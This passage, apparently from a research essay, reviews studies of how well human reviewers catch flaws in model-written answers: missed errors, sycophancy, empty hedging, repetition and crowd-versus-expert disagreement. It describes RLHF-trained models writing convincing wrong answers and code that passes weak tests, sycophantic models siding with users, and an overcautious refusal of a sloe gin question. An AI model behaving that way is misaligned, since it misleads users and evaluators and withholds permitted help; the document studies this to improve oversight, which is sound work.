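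Individual crowdworkers probably caught somewhat more errors than these figures suggest. Hosking and colleagues combined four people's verdicts on each answer by majority vote, so some workers will have noticed an error and been outvoted. If each worker independently caught 18% of the errors, the majority vote would catch only about 9%, counting ties as half.

The workers also had little time. Their instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took under three minutes. In that time they had to read the prompt and both answers, answer seven questions about each answer and give two quality scores. Many of the missed factual errors were therefore probably claims that nobody looked up. Lack of time for research can't explain the missed repetition, though, because a reader can see repetition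 without checking another source. This is weak evidence, since the researchers found repetition in only about six of the assertive answers, but it suggests that a confident tone can also hide flaws that are visible in the text itself, as flattery and vagueness are.

A control in an earlier part of the study showed that a reviewer's verdict on one flaw can depend on the rest of the answer. Hosking and colleagues sometimes put an answer to a different prompt into a pair. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also flagged it more often for factual errors and self-contradiction, neither of which depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that people quickly form an overall impression and then judge each criterion to match it. If so, a form with seven questions gives fewer than seven independent verdicts, and reviewers will judge an answer that makes a good first impression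 more leniently on all of them.

The models in this study are from 2023, so current models probably have different error rates, but reviewers' habits are less likely to have changed.

### Wrong answers with convincing arguments

People did better when they had more time and a reason to be careful, but they still missed many errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared people's verdicts with existing answer keys. In the reading task, 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups had practised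 beforehand, and Wen and colleagues had dismissed applicants who did badly in practice, including some who simply agreed with the model. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

The evaluators judged answers from two versions of a model without knowing which version had written each one. The second version had been trained further, with rewards for answers people would be likely to approve. The researchers then counted how often the evaluators approved wrong answers, using only questions that both versions had got wrong.

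| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Arguments like those that people had judged correct | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Answers like those that users of Arena preferred | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues report that evaluators' rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these figures are percentage points, and the relative increases are about 60% in both tasks. They call an approved wrong answer a "false positive", which is easy to confuse with a false alarm but in an audit is a missed flaw. Evaluators' sensitivity, the share of wrong answers they rejected, fell from 59% to 35% in the first reading experiment, from 53% to 30% in the second, and from 70% to 52% in programming.

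After the training, the evaluators approved about two thirds of the wrong reading answers. They would have approved half by flipping a coin between the two answers, so the arguments were misleading them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read properly in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely on the argument and whatever they could find by skimming. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about open-access journals because of the invented economic statistics that came with it.

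The programmers often wrote only a few simple tests, and the trained model's wrong programs were good at passing them. One such program passed all four of a programmer's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The trained model's code was also harder to follow and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that the programmers looked for first.

The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's answers. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained version (558 seconds compared with 540). In the reading task they also approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence after the model was trained. An auditor who double-checks only the verdicts that reviewers were unsure about would have missed these.

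Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since seriously criticized the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found in its code that the training cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model did not see the passage at all. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and unsurprisingly learned to sound convincing instead. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the second reading experiment with full passages and a newer model, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They still think the risk is plausible, but consider the reported effects inflated.

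This undermines the claim that ordinary training makes models mislead people, but it affects the findings about reviewers less, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study. Whatever caused the trained model to write persuasive wrong answers, 45 people with practice and a financial incentive approved about half to two thirds of them. They also approved 30% to 47% of the wrong answers the model wrote before that training.

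A developer can create similar conditions without training a model to persuade anyone. If an automated judge discards answers that look wrong and a model rewrites the rest, the flaws that reach reviewers will mostly be hard to spot at a glance. The share of flaws that reviewers catch in a raw batch may therefore be a poor guide to the share they catch after filtering. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few examples can be misled in the same way as their evaluators.

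### Asking people to rate flattery

People do recognise flattery when it is strong and someone asks them about it. Two research groups have developed questionnaires for this. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, compared chatbots instructed to agree and flatter with chatbots instructed to challenge the user. For their Perceived AI Sycophancy Scale, Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, used model-written replies to people in a conflict at work or in their private life. The replies were written at five levels, which they call critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic.

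| | Rehani and colleagues | Yu and Rau |
|---|---|---|
| Items (shortened) | Supported the user's view; disagreed (reversed); questioned the user's assumptions (reversed); flattered too much; was eager to please; tried to win the user's favour; was enthusiastic; was excited to talk to the user | Said what I wanted to hear; matched my view; sided with me to please me; gave exaggerated praise; would have agreed even if I was clearly wrong; validated my view too much |
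| Rating | 1 to 5 | 1 to 7 |
| Participants | 291, 291 and 295 | 501 (private conflicts) and 502 (work conflicts) |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.86 and 0.83 | 0.94 |

Cronbach's alpha measures whether people's ratings on the different items of a questionnaire go up and down together. Unlike Krippendorff's alpha, it does not measure agreement between reviewers. It could be high even if one person rated a chatbot as very sycophantic on every item and another rated the same chatbot as not sycophantic at all. The values in the table therefore show that each set of items measures something coherent, but not that two reviewers would reach the same verdict.

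Average ratings provide better evidence, and they show that groups of people can put degrees of flattery in the right order. Rehani and colleagues used one sample to cut their scale from 30 items to 16, a second to cut it to eight, and a third to test the finished scale. Flattering chatbots averaged 4.09 and challenging ones 2.70 in the second sample, compared with 3.94 and 2.92 in the third. Yu and Rau found that average ratings rose with the intended level of sycophancy. The rise was steepest between affirmative replies, which support the user to a limited and appropriate extent, and sycophantic ones, which praise the user and take their side.

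An audit often depends on one person's verdict, which is less reliable than an average across people. In the third sample, the average ratings for the two kinds of chatbot were 1.57 standard deviations apart. If ratings follow a bell curve and an auditor sets the cutoff halfway between the averages, a single reader would miss about 22% of the flattering chatbots and wrongly flag about 22% of the challenging ones. In the second sample, both rates would be about 12%. On the three items about flattery and eagerness to please, which are closest to what an auditor would ask, both rates would be about 26% in the third sample.

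This is a respectable result for one reader, but the task was easy because one chatbot was instructed to flatter and the other to object. The false-alarm rate is also too high for practical use. In a dataset where 5% of the answers are sycophantic, a reader with 78% sensitivity and a 22% false-alarm rate would raise about five false alarms for every correct flag. The auditor could set a higher threshold to reduce false alarms, but the reader would then miss more of the flattery.

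The two items about enthusiasm are of little use in an audit. Flattering chatbots scored only slightly higher on them than challenging ones (3.93 compared with 3.51 in the second sample), and an honest answer in a cheerful tone would score higher for sycophancy. Participants who rated a chatbot as enthusiastic tended to trust it more, while those who thought it flattered too much or was too eager to please tended to trust it less and rate its information as worse.

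Yu and Rau also found that trust and perceived competence rose from critical replies to neutral or affirmative ones, but fell again when replies became sycophantic. This seems to conflict with Naveed and Fain's finding that people were about as satisfied with a strongly sycophantic assistant as with the baseline. One likely reason for the difference is that flattery is easier to dislike when it concerns someone else's argument with a colleague. Naveed and Fain's participants were talking to the assistant themselves, whereas Yu and Rau's were judging replies to conflicts from a questionnaire.

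Neither experiment included a user who deserved the praise. If the phone-case founder had signed orders for 900 cases a month, "Your numbers hold up, and you have done the work" would be a fair assessment, but a reader might still score it high for agreement and support. Both questionnaires measure how sycophantic an answer seems, not whether its praise is justified. The false-alarm rate could be much higher for justified praise than for chatbots that openly disagree.

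### Mild flattery that nobody has mentioned

Reviewers may still miss flattery if it is mild and nobody has told them to look for it. Rehani and colleagues' study provides some evidence on this. Each participant read only one conversation before rating it, so most probably read it without sycophancy in mind, and the flattery was strong enough for them to recognise it when they answered the questions. Yu and Rau's participants read a series of replies and answered the same six questions after each one, so they knew what to look for from the second reply on.

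People who receive flattery seem to notice it less. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices debugged machine-learning code with help from a language model. The highly sycophantic version reinforced their misconceptions and led them to rely on it too much, so they did badly. Most indicated that they had not noticed the sycophancy, but they were busy with a difficult problem and the model was agreeing with their own ideas. Someone auditing a dialogue has no stake in it, and Rehani and colleagues suggest that such an outsider may be more sensitive to flattery than its recipient.

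So an auditor has an advantage over the novices, but a harder task than the readers in the questionnaire studies, who saw chatbots that were sycophantic or challenging throughout. An answer that explains why the rent is too high and then praises the founder's instincts doesn't clearly fit any of Yu and Rau's five levels, because its main message is critical but one sentence is sycophantic. A reader who rates the whole answer may well give it a low sycophancy score, since it disagrees with the user and questions her assumptions.

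Detection could get worse quickly as flattery gets milder. If mild flattery shifted ratings a third as much as the strong flattery in Rehani and colleagues' third sample, and the cutoff were again halfway between the averages, a reader would catch about 60% of the mildly flattering answers and wrongly flag about 40% of the honest ones. The one-third figure is a guess, since neither group measured flattery this mild in mostly critical answers, and the real one could be lower.

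Telling reviewers what to look for probably helps, although the evidence is weaker than it appears. Hosking and colleagues compared crowdworkers who checked a list of errors before giving an overall quality score with others who gave only the score. The first group's scores were more closely related to the errors, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the list had influenced people. But each score in the first group came from the same person who reported the errors, and anyone who thinks an answer contains an error will tend to score it lower. The other group's scores came from different people, who may have disagreed about whether there was an error at all, and that alone could explain much of the difference.

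A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same answers, some honest and some with one undeserved compliment. It would ask one group whether anything is wrong with each answer and the other whether the answer flatters the user. The difference in sensitivity and false alarms between the groups would show how much the question affects detection.

### Expressed uncertainty and empty hedging

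None of these experiments measured how often reviewers detect empty hedging in generated value data. Hosking and colleagues came closest, because one of their instructions made the models sound uncertain, but they did not distinguish hedges that conveyed real uncertainty from those that conveyed none.

The crowdworkers gave cautious answers the lowest quality ratings, and the more assertive an answer seemed, the better they rated it (a correlation of 0.68). They also flagged more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers generated with no instruction, although the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious ones. The uncertain tone might have made the workers check more carefully, or it might only have made them more suspicious.

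The group rates fit both explanations. Workers flagged 7.1% of the cautious answers. They may have caught up to 57% of the errors in those answers without raising any false alarms. Or they may have caught only 21% of the errors, the most they can have caught in answers with no instruction, and wrongly flagged about 5% of the sound answers. The formatting verdicts slightly favour the second explanation, since workers found formatting errors in 9.0% of the cautious answers and the researchers found them in 4.2%. Reviewers who simply distrust uncertain language would flag useful hedges along with empty ones.

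Some of the cautious answers were close to empty hedging. Meta's Llama 2 answered a question about how to make sloe gin by expressing doubt about whether it should say anything, calling the drink potentially dangerous and recommending a licensed distiller. The cautious instruction raised the share of answers that workers marked as refusals from 3.5% to 24%. People can evidently recognise an answer that openly declines to help, since they also agreed well about refusals in the first part of the study, with a Gwet's AC1 of 0.94, compared with 0.64 for factual errors.

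Empty hedging usually looks like an attempt to answer, and the workers' instructions said that a poor attempt was not a refusal. A reply such as "There are good arguments on both sides" stays on topic and contains no false statement, contradiction or repetition. A careful worker could honestly answer no to all seven questions about it, so the reply would pass, as would many other vague replies.

The sycophancy questionnaires don't fill this gap. Rehani and colleagues initially included hedging among nine possible aspects of sycophancy, partly because earlier researchers had counted indirect language and avoiding recommendations as ways of protecting a user's self-image, but none of the eight final items covers hedging. On Yu and Rau's scale, an empty hedge would probably count as neutral, and so score low for sycophancy, because it neither supports nor opposes the user. A developer who filtered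 a dataset with either scale could remove the flattering answers but leave the evasive ones in.

It is also hard to predict how reviewers would treat empty hedging. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that people mark uncertain answers down, while Yu and Rau's suggest that they may trust a reply that takes no side more than one that criticises the user. A test of detection would need answers with both empty and useful hedges, because a reviewer who dislikes all hedging would score very well on a set with only empty ones.

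## Flaws that show only when many answers are compared

The reviewers in these experiments judged one answer, one conversation or one pair at a time. Even a careful reviewer who works this way cannot flag flaws that show only across many answers. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback on generated text, describes a milder form of the problem, in which annotators who see a text in isolation may rate it too highly because they do not think of better alternatives.

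### Ten answers that pass one at a time

Suppose ten users each have an 81-year-old father who has fallen twice this year and wants to stay in his own house. Each user asks whether to press him to move into a care home. The facts are the same in all ten messages, but five users lean towards the move and five towards letting him stay.

| User leans towards | Answer opens with | Answer advises | Answer closes with |
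|---|---|---|---|
| Move | "This is clearly weighing on you" | Move | Talk to him honestly |
| Stay | "This is clearly weighing on you" | Stay | Talk to him honestly |
| Move | "This is clearly weighing on you" | Move | Talk to him honestly |
| Stay | "Two falls in a year are a warning" | Stay | Talk to him honestly |
| Move | "This is clearly weighing on you" | Move | Look after yourself too |
| Stay | "This is clearly weighing on you" | Stay | Talk to him honestly |
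| Stay | "This is clearly weighing on you" | Move | Talk to him honestly |
| Move | "You know your father best" | Move | Talk to him honestly |
| Stay | "This is clearly weighing on you" | Stay | Talk to him honestly |
| Move | "This is clearly weighing on you" | Move | Ask his doctor |

Every answer gives a decent reason. Those that advise the move mention the risk of a third fall, and those that advise staying mention his wishes and suggest handrails and an alarm. A reviewer reading them one at a time could reasonably pass all ten, but eight have the same opening, eight have the same moral, and nine side with the user.

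The last number is the worrying one. If the model always gave the same advice regardless of the user's leaning, it would match five of the ten. If it advised each course half the time because the case was close, it would match nine or more in only about 1% of such sets. So the model is probably following the user's leaning, even though reviewers can't identify any single answer as wrong.

A random sample seldom brings such answers together. The 200 dialogues drawn from the invented batch included only about nine pairs from the same template, and these would probably be far apart in the review queue. The review form doesn't help reviewers compare answers if its only question is whether the current answer is sycophantic.

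### How users noticed sycophancy in ChatGPT

People who use one model for months are in a better position to compare its answers. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments made on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. They read them for recurring themes, including how users had recognised sycophancy.

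Some users noticed that answer after answer opened with stock praise. Others compared successive versions of ChatGPT, or gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini and got criticism where ChatGPT had offered praise. Some reframed a question and saw the answer change with the framing, and some posed as a different person. Users also tested the model on work whose quality they already knew. In an informal version of the planted-flaw test, one founder deliberately proposed bad business ideas and reported that ChatGPT supported every one.

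Nearly all of these methods compare answers, but some are better tests than others. One user compared the answer to a question about whether bananas had made them ill with the answer to a neutral request for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas. The second answer was more balanced, which was appropriate because the user had asked for something different and left out the symptom. Another user complained that ChatGPT reversed itself on dental care and car trouble. That could be sycophancy, but a model that samples its words at random will sometimes contradict itself anyway. To tell the two apart, someone has to check whether the changes follow the user's stance.

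The Reddit posts cannot show how often people detect sycophancy. Noshin and colleagues found them by searching for words such as "flattery" and "sycophantic", but people who don't notice flattery have no reason to post about it. Most of the misled novices in *Invisible Saboteurs*, for example, would have had nothing to report. The false-alarm rate is also unknown, because no one checked whether the answers users complained about were sycophantic. Noshin and colleagues also note that Reddit's users are younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than most people.

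In one count, about 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and about 10% expressed positive ones. These percentages are limited evidence because they come from word lists. The search terms also included "conversation", "letter" and "press", which must have brought in a lot of unrelated material.

Comparing model versions from memory can also be unreliable. One user recalled that the April version of GPT-4o was objective and that versions after May were too agreeable. But according to OpenAI's account, the most notorious sycophancy began in late April and ended within days, although the user may have meant an earlier April version.

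### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

That update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment, in its account of 2 May, was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

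OpenAI's standard behaviour tests generally looked good before the launch. The user trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The testers who found the model slightly off did so during what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", in which experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well spend a long time with each new model. Some of them were worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

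OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and began the rollout on Thursday 24 April, finishing it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In its account of 2 May, it said it would also add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model earlier. It committed to blocking a launch over behaviour or personality problems on qualitative evidence alone, even when user trials look good.

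The testers may have sensed the change because they saw many answers from the same model and knew how its predecessors had behaved, whereas a user who clicks thumbs-up rates one answer. This is a guess, because OpenAI does not say how many testers had doubts or publish the answers they saw, and a single answer might have been enough to reveal the problem. But people who had noticed a pattern and had no form for recording it would probably say something like "slightly off". If OpenAI had asked them to compare twenty answers from the old and new versions side by side and describe the difference, they might have been able to say what had changed.

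### Repeated sentence patterns

Software can count some kinds of repetition that readers notice only vaguely. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) looks for repeated grammar. Software labels every word with its part of speech, and a sequence of labels that recurs often enough across a collection of texts counts as a template. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both have the same sequence of seven labels.

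The researchers calculate the share of texts with at least one template and the number of templates per word. They also compress the sequence of labels with an ordinary file-compression program, since repetitive sequences shrink more. In summaries of film reviews, on average 95% of the models' texts contained a template six words long, compared with 38% of human texts. The 38% averages human-written summaries (46%) with the reviews themselves (29%), so the 46% is a fairer comparison.

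Length matters too, because a longer text has more chances to contain a template. The figures for GPT-4o show how much the result depends on the measure.

| Text | Human texts with a template | GPT-4o texts with a template | Templates per word, human | Templates per word, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film summaries | 46.4% | 98.2% | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| News summaries | 36.0% | 91.0% | 0.013 | 0.026 |
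| Medical reviews | 83.3% | 95.7% | 0.049 | 0.011 |

GPT-4o used about as many templates per word as people did in film summaries, twice as many on news, and far fewer on medical evidence, where people follow a set form. Other models did worse, with Llama-3-70B using nearly four times as many templates per word as people in the film summaries.

Generated training data is at least as repetitive. Shaib and colleagues gave a small open model, OLMo-7B, the instructions used to generate Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook passages, blog posts and stories, and 99.1% of the texts it wrote contained a template. Making the model's word choice more random barely helped. Between 95.8% and 97.8% of its film summaries contained a template at every setting they tried.

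These models are from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but the method still works on any large enough collection of texts. It can't work on a single text, where a template looks like any other sentence. It also measures only grammar, so it would miss the repetition if the ten answers about the father varied every sentence but still ended with the same moral.

### Repeated ideas

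In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured repeated ideas by having each of more than 70 models answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. They used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8.

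Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models produced identical mottos for a self-help page. Using several models may therefore add less variety to a dataset than a developer expects.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. Answers to unrelated prompts have a similarity of only about 0.1, but they don't share a topic. Jiang and colleagues, in the current version of their paper, describe that figure as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.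 Depending on how they separated the ideas, 20% or 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues reported 61.2% for all same-prompt pairs in one of their tests. Some excess similarity remains, but much of the original figure comes from answers sharing a topic.

Nobody in this dispute knows how varied people's answers would be. People reuse metaphors too, and have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of human answers for comparison but left it out because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

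For an audit, their other method is more useful. They had a model read 750 metaphors about time and name what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5%. They then calculated the effective number of ideas,

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of idea i. If four ideas are equally common, N is 4, and if one dominates, N is close to 1. Among the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor, it was 1.86. The closing morals in the example about the father have shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, which gives 1.9. An auditor can do this with any feature that a reviewer can name in a few words, and a second reviewer can check the labels, which is hardly possible with a similarity of 0.8.

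Rewording the prompt is an easy remedy, but it may have only a limited effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or the most obvious metaphor, the share of classifiable answers using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly.

### Whether readers recognise formulaic text

Human reviewers may even encourage repetition. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier research that traced the narrowing of models' writing partly to typicality bias, the tendency of human preference data to favour familiar text. It also cites work which found that automated judges favour text they can easily predict. Keeping only the answers that a judge or a crowd likes best could therefore make a dataset more repetitive.

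*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites evidence that preference training is the stage where variety drops. After this training, 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions produced answers that all meant the same thing. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and a model that has learned the right answer should repeat it.

Asking reviewers directly whether a text is formulaic does not work well either. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 19 experts about "slop", the popular word for generic, low-quality AI text. They turned the replies into seven labels, one of which, structure, covers repetition and templated writing. Three professional copy-editors did a pilot round and discussed the guide, then marked up news articles and short answers to search queries. All three read the same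 45 articles and 10 answers so that the researchers could measure agreement.

Kappa for the three pairs of editors was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 on whether a text was slop overall, about what guessing would give. Shaib and colleagues caution that slop was uncommon, which lowers kappa, but the editors disagreed more than that can explain. They applied the label to 36% of articles on average, and at that rate reviewers who catch 90% of flaws and wrongly flag 5% of sound texts would reach a kappa of about 0.7.

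The editors agreed more on which passages were bad. Between 64% and 80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with another's, though this measure does not correct for chance. They often disagreed about what was wrong with those passages. Gwet's AC1 was 0.75 for factual errors but 0.15 for structure, the lowest of the seven labels.

One likely reason is that a phrase looks formulaic only to someone who has seen it many times, and three editors have read different things. Calibration sessions can settle what a label means, but they can't give editors the same reading history. Counting how often an opening occurs in the dataset avoids the problem.

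Three automated judges, including GPT-5, labeled only 3% to 8% of the texts as slop, and their agreement with the human labels was close to zero. This is weak evidence about the judges, because the human annotators barely agreed with one another.

### Reading answers in groups and in reversed pairs

An audit for these flaws needs two samples besides the ordinary random one. The first is made up of groups of answers to the same prompt, such as ten answers to each of 20 prompts, which take ten hours to review at three minutes each. The reviewer notes each answer's opening, advice and moral in a few words, and the auditor counts how often each one appears. If the dataset has only one answer per prompt, the auditor can group examples by template or by the value they are meant to teach. This sample should not replace the random one, because the design effect makes it poor for estimating the rate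 of flaws in single answers.

The developer has to decide in advance how much repetition is too much, since some repetition is desirable. In a dataset about honest feedback, every answer should be honest, but the answers shouldn't all use the same four sentences.

The second sample consists of paired prompts that differ only in the user's stance. In one version, the user is sure that her phone-case shop will succeed. In the other, the shop is her sister's idea and the user thinks it is a mistake. The rent, the profit per case and the town stay the same, so the verdict on the shop should too. A choice that properly depends on what the user wants, such as whether to take a job abroad, makes a bad pair because the advice should change.

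| Verdict for the enthusiastic user | Verdict for the sceptical user | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Open the shop | Don't open it | The model follows the user |
| Don't open it | Open the shop | The model contradicts the user |
| Don't open it | Don't open it | The stance made no difference |
| No clear verdict | No clear verdict | Consistent, but possibly empty hedging |

A consistent pair can still be wrong, since a model that recommended the shop to both users would also pass. Reviewers should record the verdict in each answer without seeing the other, so that the first doesn't influence how they read the second. Sixty pairs take six hours to review, and if the verdict shifts to match the user's stance in none of them, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such shifts is 4.9%. If a training set has no such pairs, as most won't, the auditor can reverse the stance in existing prompts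 and have the generating model answer the new versions, although this tests the generator as much as the dataset.

Reversed pairs can also expose mild flattery that leaves the verdict unchanged. Suppose the model advises both the enthusiast and the sceptic against the shop, but tells each of them that she has good business instincts. Their instincts about the shop are opposite and they have given no other evidence of their judgement, so the reviewer can tell without an answer key that at least one of the compliments is undeserved.

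## Crowdworkers and domain experts compared

Anyone who reads both answers in a reversed pair can see that one of the compliments is undeserved, but reviewers can't see other flaws without the right knowledge. Suppose a user who takes lithium for bipolar disorder has hurt her back and asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a week. The model answers, "You know your body best, and a short course of ibuprofen is fine for most people."

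A pharmacist, who knows the subject, would object because ibuprofen can raise lithium to toxic levels. A reviewer who knows the developer's written specification might object because the model is supposed to give users the relevant facts and not simply defer to their instincts. Someone who has read thousands of model-written answers might recognise "You know your body best" as a stock phrase. A reviewer can have one of these kinds of expertise without the others. For example, a pharmacist may never have read the specification.

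Studies that compare experts with crowdworkers mostly test knowledge of the subject. Some evidence covers knowledge of written rules, but very little covers familiarity with model-written prose. The copy-editors who marked up "slop" were experts on prose in general, and they barely agreed on which texts were formulaic. OpenAI's testers knew both the Model Spec and the company's earlier models, so it's unclear which, if either, explains their vague unease about GPT-4o. None of the studies discussed here tested familiarity directly by giving texts with the same planted flaws to people who have read many model answers and people who have read few.

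### Crowd and expert verdicts on the same pairs

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalysed MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 pairs of model answers. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each pair. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs, so any "expert verdict" on those depends on a tie-breaking rule. Jha's main analysis avoids this by using only the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. On 23.6% of these, the two groups gave different verdicts (better, worse or tied), and on 9.2% they named opposite winners.

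Expertise need not explain all of this difference. Suppose crowdworkers and experts were interchangeable, and each person gave the most common verdict on a pair with probability two thirds and each of the other two verdicts with probability one sixth. Two people would then disagree half the time, as the experts did. Where each group was unanimous, the two groups would still give different verdicts on 20% of pairs and name opposite winners on up to 10%. Some pairs are surely easier than others, which would make chance disagreement somewhat less common, but chance could still account for much of the 23.6%.

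Jha's other dataset, MT-Bench, suggests the same thing. Both of its groups had some expertise, as one was the benchmark's authors and the other was recruited specialists. They gave different verdicts on 30.5% of 246 comparable items and named opposite winners on 8.5%. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would also have to compare two separate groups of crowdworkers, but they can't do this with MultiPref because only two crowdworkers judged each pair.

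### Why a stable ranking is little comfort

Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref by how often each won, and the crowd and expert rankings were identical. The same was true of the six models in MT-Bench.

Crowdworkers and experts can disagree on many individual comparisons and still rank models the same way, because rankings depend on averages. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 prompts, and crowdworkers and experts pick opposite winners on 92 of them. If switching from crowd to expert labels gives each model 46 of the other's wins, neither model's win rate changes. But if those 1,000 pairs are training data, the switch would change which answer the model is trained to imitate in 92 of them. An auditor checking individual pairs would have to decide which label was right in each of those cases.

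The rankings were also less secure than they look. Switching from one group to the other changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates they had a 38% chance of swapping places. When he resampled the pairs, at least one model changed position in 28% of the resamples. With ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, the estimated probability of at least one change rises to 86%.

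Jha also asked three open-weight models to judge a sample of the pairs, showing them each pair in both orders. On pairs where a model gave the same verdict both times, all three models agreed more with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. When he included the pairs where the order changed the verdict, the difference fell to 2.2 to 4.3 points and was no longer clearly above zero for two of the models.

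The judges' lean toward crowdworkers is small, and its cause is unknown. Jha first suspected noise in the labels, but then the most consistent judge should have leaned most, and it leaned least. He suggests that the judges may have learned crowd tastes from their training data, though he could not test this. A developer may therefore find that a judge looks slightly better when checked against crowdworkers than against experts. Anyone who claims that a judge "agrees with humans" should say whether those humans were crowdworkers or experts.

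### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Even if experts disagree on half of ordinary pairs, they might do better in their own field. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust et al., 2026) tested this with three certified psychiatrists. Rater A treats children and adolescents and had four years of clinical experience, Rater B treats adults and had 13, and Rater C treats both and had eight. Rater C also described a cultural approach, which considers a patient's background and community.

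The research team wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and drinking. Four models answered each message. After a 90-minute practice session with the rating scales, the psychiatrists independently rated all 360 answers on eight criteria, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them.

The main measure is the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or inconsistency. By a common guideline, values below 0.40 are poor.

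| Criterion | Intraclass correlation, single rater | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | −0.20 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.21 |

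Ratings diverged most on answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least on answers to users with ADHD. The difference was modest, about 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

Correctness is the most troubling row, because clinical training should help most there. However, the study can't show whether psychiatrists catch more clinical errors than other people would, because it had no lay reviewers and no planted errors. If few of the answers contained a serious mistake, the raters also had little to agree on. The two harm criteria probably have this problem. Rater C's scores on them averaged 4.73 and 4.78, so they hardly distinguished one answer from another.

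The paper is also inconsistent about what those scores mean. On its rating scale, 5 means no foreseeable harm, but its analysis treats C's high scores as evidence that C saw more harm than the others did. If C followed the scale, C considered the answers almost harmless but unsatisfactory in other ways.

The expert raters also formed overall impressions, a habit that Hosking and colleagues suspected in crowdworkers. Severity and likelihood of harm are separate questions, but their ratings had a correlation of 0.91. B's ratings for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90, although an answer can be warm without mentioning the limits of an AI.

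### The clinical philosophies behind the ratings

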